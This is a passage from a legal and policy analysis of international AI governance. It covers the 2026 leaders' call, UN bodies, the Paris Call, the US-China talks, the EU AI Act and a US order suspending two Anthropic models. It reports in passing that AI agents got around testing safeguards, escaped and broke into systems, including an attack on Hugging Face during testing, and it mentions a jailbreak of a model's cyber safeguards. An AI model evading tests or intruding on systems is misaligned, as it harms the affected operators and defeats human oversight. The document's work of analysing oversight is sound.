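Companies can also narrow their promises without openly breaking them. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment to embedded evaluators but finds that the laboratories are not giving the full employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. METR's access, for example, excludes model architecture. A risk assessor might need this information because architecture can affect how well humans can monitor a model.

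Amodei does not really dispute the objection. Zvi quotes his statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and Amodei asks for a law for that reason. OpenAI wants shared standards for a similar reason, so that more cautious companies are not at a disadvantage, but it has not said who would enforce them.

### If a foreign state were behind the campaign

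If a foreign government secretly wrote an open letter against American AI development and told a campaign group to publish it, the publication would count as the government's own act because the group acted on its instructions. But the letter would still be only persuasion, which American officials could ignore as they can ignore an ambassador who makes the same argument in person.

The secrecy could violate American law. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register and disclose that work, with some exceptions, and wilful violations are crimes. A campaigner who merely agrees with a foreign government does not have to register.

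The foreign government could be intervening unlawfully if it told the group to threaten a company's staff until Washington changed its policy. If the group wrecked a data centre on the government's orders, international law would treat the damage as if the government's own agents had done it.

A foreign intelligence service could recruit an embedded evaluator to gain access to a frontier laboratory's systems. This would be espionage, and the evaluator could face prosecution for stealing trade secrets. The risk gives companies a legitimate reason to restrict what evaluators see, but they could also use it as an excuse for restrictions they want for other reasons.

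## The September 2026 leaders' call, the United Nations and the US–China talks

Governments, unlike campaigners, can agree by treaty to limit their own freedom and let other governments check that they comply. In late 2026 several groups of states called for steps toward such agreements. The two main declarations they signed are not binding, and the American and Chinese governments signed neither.

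### The leaders' call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal on 21 September 2026. They and the other signatories were worried because capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and broken into real systems. In the official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they make three demands:

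1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
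3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders do not ask anyone to slow down or stop. Their first demand, for mandatory testing before release, is oddly addressed to companies, which can test their own models but cannot make testing mandatory as a government can. Testing before release would also come too late to prevent some of the incidents that prompted the appeal. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, before any question of release arose.

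The third demand is the most ambitious, though "explore creating" is not a commitment to create anything. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the leaders did not say which thresholds would trigger a meeting. Someone would also have to notice that a model had crossed a threshold, and at present the developer usually knows first.

Press reports differ on how many countries signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission. The official list has 22 names, including Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the Commission, and two Finns, Stubb and his prime minister, Petteri Orpo. That leaves 20 countries, which matches the Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).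 Stanciuc's count probably includes Finland twice, although the list was open and another country could have joined overnight. Not all the signatories were national leaders, since foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list, so most frontier programmes are outside the signatories' territory. The signatories still have some leverage over those programmes, because the Netherlands is home to ASML and the Commission enforces EU law on models sold in Europe. A coalition could try to use such leverage, but these leaders did not threaten to.

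Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the leaders are wasting time. He argues, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate and that the companies could carry on in the meantime. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing European rules and anti-hacking laws now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that using existing law is quicker, because nobody has to negotiate it. But it works only where a government has jurisdiction and the will to prosecute, and it would do little about a Chinese laboratory with no business in Europe or America.

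### What the UN's two AI bodies can do

The United Nations already had two bodies for AI when the leaders made their appeal. UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance* (2026) traces their mandate to the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, both from 2024. The General Assembly created the bodies in August 2025 and limited their work to non-military uses of AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They assess research and write reports that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. In June 2026 the Panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", but it is not allowed to tell a government to shut down a project.

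The Panel also has no right to enter a laboratory or demand its data. When it published its first thematic brief on 21 September, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, could only encourage experts from frontier companies and safety institutes to engage with it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). For a country with no testing institute of its own, the Panel is still considerably better than company press releases, but its evidence about unreleased models will be only as good as what the companies choose to share.

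All UN members can speak at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres complained there that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). According to GDN Online, the organisers did not intend the Dialogue to produce a treaty. It gives small states a hearing they would not get in talks between the United States and China, but it cannot impose anything on either country.

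The Security Council can impose measures, but so far it has only heard speeches on this subject. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed it on 23 September. The Council may invite anyone who can supply useful information, and a briefing does not oblige its members to act. At an open debate on 24 November, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks. He also wanted AI companies to be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

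### The Paris Call

France had not joined the Finnish and Norwegian list, but on 9 November President Emmanuel Macron convened a remote meeting of governments and companies and announced his own declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the September appeal as part of the groundwork and commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards.

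Developers also signed the declaration, which is its main difference from the September appeal. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Google and Meta did not sign. The companies that signed promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

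Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. The complaint is fair, since Libnanews found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French announcement, and a promise to shut down a faulty system is hard to test if the developer decides which faults count.

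Macron seems to have seen the problem. Two weeks later, in a video message to a UN summit in Barbados, he said that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had now signed, and argued that agreeing to the principles should be a condition of market access. FinanzNachrichten's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports both statements. Such a condition would give the declaration force without a treaty, but France would need the support of its EU partners, since it shares a single market with them.

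### Guterres's request for a framework within a year

At the Barbados summit in Bridgetown on 23 November, Guterres called on states "to develop within the next year a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He wanted it backed by independent and credible oversight. According to allAfrica (2026), he asked members on the same occasion only to begin discussions on the framework, which would leave governments little time to finish a text within the year.

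States have reached agreements faster when the subject was narrow and the accident recent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of October a convention was in force that obliges states to notify one another of nuclear accidents with cross-border effects. An agreement to report serious AI incidents could conceivably follow the same path. Guterres has suggested a wider starting point of agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Each of these would raise the question of who may inspect AI laboratories.

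The framework may end up offering shared guidance rather than setting limits. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the summit sought common principles and methods that countries could adapt to their own systems, not a treaty or binding rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said at the summit that high-income countries have about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six. For a government without such a team, help with testing models and handling failures is more urgent than a cap on training runs in California.

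Many participants also wanted more AI for their own countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes a proposal for shared regional pools of graphics processors that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said each country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Such governments may well support inspections of the largest developers, but they are much less likely to support a general halt, which could leave them permanently behind.

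Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework. Guterres has said he will advise his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI.

### Convening, mediating, arbitrating and enforcing

Everything described so far is convening, in which someone calls a meeting, sets an agenda and perhaps drafts a text, and each government decides what to accept. The General Assembly has given the Global Dialogue a mandate to do this for AI. No international body has an AI-specific mandate that goes further, although some have general powers that could extend to AI.

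A mediator carries proposals between the parties and suggests terms, which they can refuse. The UN secretary-general can offer this service, known as good offices, in almost any dispute, but cannot make anyone accept it. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, says he wants to broker a global AI agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The chair controls the agenda of the group, which includes both the United States and China, and Britain can also offer the testing expertise of its AI Security Institute. But neither country has appointed Burnham as mediator, and China may doubt the neutrality of one of the United States' closest allies.

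Arbitrators and courts decide disputes according to law, and their decisions bind the parties, but the parties must first consent. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued it, and China has no such acceptance in force. A state that has consented may still refuse to cooperate. China accepted compulsory settlement of many maritime disputes when it joined the law of the sea convention, but it refused to take part in the case the Philippines brought over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 award. In a case about AI, judges would also have little law to apply, because no treaty limits how capable a model may be.

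The General Assembly could partly get around this by asking the Court for an advisory opinion on what states owe one another when they host dangerous AI programmes. Neither the United States nor China could veto the request. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court said that states must exercise due diligence to prevent significant environmental harm, including by regulating private companies. An opinion on AI would not be binding, but if the judges found a similar duty, a country harmed by a foreign AI system would have a stronger argument that the host state had breached international law, which is the first condition for countermeasures.

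Enforcement means compelling a state to comply even if it objects. In the UN system the Security Council has this power.

### What the Security Council could order

Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to act once it determines there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, even if the state concerned has broken no law. The Council has interpreted threats to the peace very broadly, and in 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. It could probably also apply the term to an AI programme that its members considered dangerous enough.

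Any UN member can bring a dispute to the Security Council's attention, and the secretary-general can raise any matter that he thinks may threaten peace. If the Council then found that a training run in state B threatened the peace, it could call on B under Article 40 to suspend the run as a provisional measure while the Council considered the facts. If B refused, Article 41 would allow measures short of force, such as a ban on supplying B with chips or a freeze on the developer's foreign assets. Article 42 allows force if those measures are or would be inadequate. All UN members have agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, so each government would have to impose the chip ban on its own companies.

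B would object that its laboratories are a domestic matter. Article 2(7) of the Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in such matters, would not protect it from enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which the article exempts. South Africa relied on the article for years to keep the UN out of its racial policies, but the General Assembly discussed them anyway, and in 1977 the Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo. In practice, the UN has never needed the exemption to discuss a state's policies or make recommendations, but it would need it to order a state to stop a training run.

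The nearest precedent for such an order is the Council's treatment of Iran. In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment, and in December it imposed sanctions. Iran replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty guaranteed its right to peaceful nuclear technology. The order still bound Iran, because obligations under the Charter prevail over those in other treaties. Likewise, the freedom to arm that the judges recognised in the Nicaragua case would not protect an AI programme from a Chapter VII decision, a limit B accepted when it joined the UN.

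The precedent is of limited use for two reasons. First, Iran kept enriching uranium despite the sanctions. Second, the Council had reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had worked in Iran and whose board had found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement. With AI, the Council would have to rely on national intelligence services or the developer itself. After the dispute over Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003, many governments would want stronger evidence than an intelligence briefing.

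### How the veto protects the two leading AI states

A substantive Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either can block a Chapter VII order against itself. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but that rule covers peaceful settlement under Chapter VI and regional arrangements, not enforcement. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the Council can put AI on its agenda and hear from chief executives even if a permanent member objects.

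After Nicaragua won its case, it asked the Council to call for full compliance with the Court's judgment, as the Charter permits when a losing party does not comply. In October 1986 eleven members voted for the resolution, but the United States vetoed it.

A permanent member can also use its veto to protect friendly countries. That leaves only countries that no permanent member wants to shield as possible targets, and few of them could build a frontier model. The United States and China could even use the Council to impose limits on everyone else that they would never accept for themselves. They would need seven other votes, so seven of the ten elected members could block them by abstaining. Guterres has called it extremely dangerous that the capacity to weaponise AI is concentrated in two countries and a few companies, and such limits would make that concentration permanent.

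After a veto, the General Assembly can take up the matter, and since 2022 it has had to hold a debate within ten working days. It can recommend sanctions or even collective measures, which willing states may adopt as far as their other obligations allow. Unlike a binding Council decision, a recommendation does not release them from a trade agreement.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

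Any limit on the two leading states therefore depends on their agreement. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement covered only one use of AI and did not restrict which models either country could build.

Donald Trump and Xi went a little further at their summit in September 2026. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement the next day referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", but China said only that it valued the American use of it. The wording may affect the agenda, because American chip controls, which China wants lifted, could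 fit more easily into talks about AI in general than into talks about superintelligence.

An incident channel lets one government tell the other that a runaway system came from a company's failed test and was not an attack. If an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face hit a foreign ministry, that message could prevent a serious misunderstanding. The channel doesn't limit anyone's research, but limits can come later. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting strategic missiles.

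The AI channel also has to work during an actual incident. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing declined. To make the AI channel more reliable than that, the two governments would need to agree on what counts as an incident, how soon each must report it, and whether a report can be used against the company involved. The last point matters because a developer that expects to be punished for reporting an AI system's escape will be tempted to describe it as a minor fault.

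The day after the American announcement, Trump ruled out a slowdown, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". This was a public statement of policy and does not show that China had asked for a slowdown in the talks.

### Competing ideas of who should be in charge

The Trump administration objects to international control of AI in principle. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration prefers voluntary commitments at home and direct dealings with China. Supporters of this approach can argue that a global regulator would be slow and would give authoritarian governments a say over American companies. The drawback is that everyone else has to rely on promises they had no part in making.

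China presents itself as the defender of wider participation. At an annual conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which his government wanted to base in Shanghai. Guterres made a similar argument at the conference a year later. UN News' *Guterres* (2026) quotes him saying that technology which will shape humanity's future "must be shaped by all of humanity".

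The Chinese proposal appeals to poorer countries because it concentrates on sharing technology and building capacity. That focus also makes it a weak instrument for restraining anyone. The organisation would be based in a country with its own frontier programme, so outsiders would doubt its independence if it had to criticise a Chinese laboratory. Under the law of treaties, an organisation's founding agreement binds only the states that join. If the United States stayed out, it would have no obligations to the organisation, just as China would have none to the club of democracies in Amodei's plan.

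The middle powers share an interest in being consulted but agree on little else. Finland and Norway want an institution that can verify, while Britain wants to be the broker. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in Macron's November meeting and supported closer exchanges on risk assessment, but Libnanews reports that she also stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her position is compatible with common tests but hard to reconcile with a single inspectorate.

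### Verification and the consent it needs

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier*, published by Just Security in November 2026, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly propose basing oversight on verification and audit. The two need different kinds of consent. Verification here means that one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement. An audit examines a developer's records and safety controls, and can take place without an agreement between states.

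A company can consent to an audit by contract, as Anthropic did with METR, and its home government can make audits compulsory by law. Neither arrangement gives foreign governments any rights. Even if the company consents, it may need a licence to let foreign auditors in, because American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export.

Verification between states requires the host state's consent, given in a treaty or at least a specific agreement. If a developer trains its models in several countries, each of them has to consent. Each host state would then have to pass laws requiring private companies to admit inspectors.

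Støre compared his proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA shows how far consent-based inspection can go, but its compulsory, comprehensive inspections apply only to states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian facilities they have offered. An AI agency on the same terms would have broad inspection powers in countries such as Finland but could inspect the leading laboratories only by invitation.

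States can also refuse or withdraw consent to inspections when they are most needed. In 1993 the IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites in North Korea. The government refused, announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and did so in 2003. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter on paper because any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no state has ever done so. The American law that implements the convention also allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and a president could make that claim about almost any frontier AI laboratory.

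Rivals have nevertheless accepted intrusive checks when both sides had to submit to them. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. They watched the gates and checked large vehicles leaving, but did not search the whole factory. A missile had to leave by road or rail, whereas a trained model can be sent over a network or used on site to help build the next one. AI inspectors would therefore need access to records of how the developer uses its chips, and each government would have to decide whether it could show a rival those records without giving away the model.

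## The EU AI Act and the US order that suspended two Anthropic models

A government can set conditions on the models sold in its market, or give orders to a company on its own territory, without a treaty or another state's consent. The European Union's AI Act sets such conditions for both foreign and European developers. In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models. Both measures affected people and companies far beyond the borders of the governments that imposed them.

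### How a foreign developer comes under the EU AI Act

The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. Under the definitions reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider does this when it first supplies the model, paid or free, for distribution or use in the Union as part of a commercial activity. An American company that offers a free chatbot in Lisbon therefore comes under the Act even if it has no offices, employees or servers in Europe.

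The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a dangerous model that a government trained only for its own armed forces. It also exempts models made solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions.

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there. European officials then have someone inside the EU to deal with. Like every provider, it must also keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source models from the documentation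 duties unless they carry systemic risk.

### The presumption of systemic risk at 10^25 operations

A model poses systemic risk, roughly, if it is capable enough that its faults or misuse could do large-scale harm across the Union. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes a model is this capable once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation by a computer. At a realistic rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would pass this threshold in about 29 days.

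A company may exceed the threshold, even a hundredfold, if it meets the duties that crossing it triggers. It may also try to show that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate an equally capable model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold as training methods improve. It needs this flexibility because more efficient training produces the same abilities with fewer operations.

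Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* states that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their compute in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission while a training run is still in progress. The notice does not give the Commission the power to stop the run.

The provider must then test the model, including with adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* shows that these include risks from the model's development. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offences and AI acting outside human control among the dangers providers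 must address. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed a voluntary code of practice that providers can use to show they comply, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

### What the Commission can demand and what it has used

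These duties began in August 2025, with extra time for models already on sale, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office in Brussels handles most of the enforcement.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers about compliance | Requests sent in late August |
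| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or through independent experts | None announced |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | Seek compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | None announced |
| Interim order (Regulation 2026/1755) | Keep a model off the market before proceedings open | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

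When the European Commission evaluates a model, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act already allows it access to the source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds access to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and anything else the provider's own employees can access. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. By comparison, METR's team at Anthropic is not allowed to see the architecture of the models.

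Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses can be fined. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, after which it can make the provider's promises binding.

An interim order is quicker. The Commission can issue one if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it finds a prima facie infringement. A company would have a fair argument for challenging such an order in court, because the implementing regulation rests on two clauses of the Act that authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining procedures, and the power to keep a product off the market is arguably much more than a procedural detail.

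So far the Commission has mainly requested information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates the requests to 29 August and separates two groups that press reports tend to merge. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. More than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data had to supply those summaries and explain how they respect copyright. The figure of more than 30 therefore mostly reflects copyright enforcement rather than the number of laboratories the Commission is questioning about safety.

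Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* names Anthropic and OpenAI as recipients of the safety questions and calls the matter an investigation, though a request for information does not establish a breach. The Commission had not named the recipients when Arab48 reported on 11 October that officials were still reviewing the replies.

Officials will also need people and equipment to judge the answers. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. On 31 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was gaining another 38 people. The Commission has appointed 60 outside experts to a scientific panel, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments. This is a serious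 effort for a regulator, though it is still small compared with the laboratories that officials have to check.

### The size of a fine

The Commission could fine a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion in the preceding financial year up to €600 million, which is 3 per cent of that turnover. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, because it is then more than 3 per cent of turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could therefore be fined up to 30 per cent of a year's sales.

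Basing the fine on the preceding year's turnover favours a company that is growing quickly. If the larger provider's turnover has since tripled to €60 billion, the maximum fine is only 1 per cent of its current sales. A rich developer could decide to pay the fine, at least once. The 7 per cent maximum cited in many news reports applies to other violations, such as banned AI practices.

Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of what it did. The Commission first sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to answer in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

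### Models that escape before release

The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a difficulty in the Act, because OpenAI's agents were still in testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* gives the usual reading, that models in research or prototyping are outside the law until a provider puts them on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules will not apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

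This reading has an understandable purpose, but the Act's text does not support it well. When a model breaks into a server, nobody is supplying it for commercial use. The exception for tests in real-world conditions does not fit either, because the Act defines these as tests of a system for its intended purpose, and no one intended the attack. The Commission would have an easier case if the agents ran on a model already on sale in Europe, because its provider must already manage systemic risk.

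### The order of 12 June

Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reports that the American order came three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, the letter required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, for any foreign national inside or outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

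Anthropic shut Americans out as well because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require this. EIN Presswire is a press-release service and therefore a weak source, but its explanation makes sense. A billing address does not show nationality, since a French engineer living in Texas has an American one, and a corporate account could have hundreds of users whose passports Anthropic has never seen. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

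The government has not published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has used these "is-informed" letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had apparently never used one against all foreigners at once.

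The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, meaning a way to get around a model's safeguards. According to Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, the safeguards were supposed to limit the use of Fable 5 for certain cybersecurity tasks, including finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow, said other companies' models had similar weaknesses, and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. If Anthropic is right about the other models, it is hard to see why only it received an order. Just Security notes speculation that the administration was targeting the company, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a justified emergency measure or was motivated by a grudge without seeing the government's evidence.

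The June accounts do not give an end date for the suspension or any condition that Anthropic had to meet first. Because the order is secret, outsiders cannot read it to find out. Just Security urged the Commerce Department to explain publicly what the threat was and how a company could remove it. Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was transparent and based on technical facts.

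### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later the administration got a similar result from OpenAI by asking. Reuters reported on 26 June that OpenAI was delaying the full launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 government-approved organisations received a preview. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) says the request followed concerns from two White House offices, and that officials wanted to give intelligence agencies time to find threats before hostile governments could use the models.

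Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, wrote on 8 July that the White House had cleared the launch of OpenAI's models after technical testing. OpenAI planned to release them the next day, 13 days after the limited preview began. A June executive order asked agencies to design a framework for voluntary early access of up to 30 days before a wider release (Fortune, 2026), and the wait was within that limit.

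OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. Any company would find it hard to refuse such a request two weeks after a government letter had suspended a competitor's best models. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's suspension, so the order cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

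### Restricting access and restricting development

These measures mainly restrict who can use a model, and none forbids a company to train the next one. OpenAI could keep training while the White House tested GPT-5.6, and a developer that withdraws a model from Europe can still use it at home. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, so the June order evidently halted its work only briefly, if at all.

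An access ban can still slow development indirectly, because sales pay for chips and researchers, and investors will spend less on training if they expect the government to block the finished product. A ban would have to be long or unpredictable to have this effect, and a 13-day delay is neither. A short ban might even help research a little, because the company can run experiments on chips that would otherwise serve customers.

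The American order could also have slowed Anthropic's work on the two models, because it denied the company's own foreign staff access to them. Some of those staff may have been needed to fix the jailbreak. However, American employees could continue working on the two models, and the order did not cover any others.

The EU's rules can add work before release, since a provider has to test and secure a model it wants to sell there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also extends them to internal use that is essential for a product or service supplied to others, or that affects people's rights in the Union. This might cover an unreleased model that runs part of a public service, but probably not one that only helps researchers design its successor, which is a large gap for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement.

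### The objection that EU rules are extraterritorial

The law firms Cooley and Freshfields describe the Act's scope as extraterritorial. The American government resents European digital rules that affect American companies, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

The complaint has some merit. Frontier models are so expensive that a developer normally trains one for the whole world. If the EU makes the company change how it tests or secures the model, users in the United States get the changed version too, although no one they elected approved the rule. The Commission can also ask for weights stored in California and, according to Fortune, interview company staff during an investigation.

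Defenders of the Act can reply that no company has to sell in Europe. The EU is setting conditions for its own market, as the United States does when it requires foreign drug makers to pass American tests. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable. Leaving is expensive, since the EU has about 450 million people and many multinational customers want the same software in every office. But a company has no right to sell in a foreign market on its own terms, and the expense of leaving does not make a condition of sale coercion of the company's home state.

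This reply works only if the Act is limited to companies that choose to sell in Europe. If the Commission applies it to models that escape from testing, a developer that has never offered a model in Europe could still break European law, and could not avoid this by withdrawing from the market. The Commission would then have to base its jurisdiction on the harm done in Europe, which is a recognised but more disputed basis for regulating conduct abroad.

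### Users abroad and conflicting orders

Anthropic is American, so the United States did not need to claim authority over foreign companies in June. It also made no demand of any foreign government. Given the Nicaragua judgment, governments whose citizens lost access to the models would have struggled to call the order unlawful intervention, though some might have had a complaint under a trade agreement.

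Foreign users had less protection than American developers have under the EU Act. A developer can read the rules in advance, answer the Commission's findings and go to court. A company in Toronto that had begun to use Fable 5 lost access within hours, had no hearing, and could not have prevented the loss by changing its own conduct. Public bodies are exposed too. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, but an agency staffed by Europeans cannot use a model that is closed to all foreign nationals. Such episodes help explain why middle powers want AI that no foreign government can cut off.

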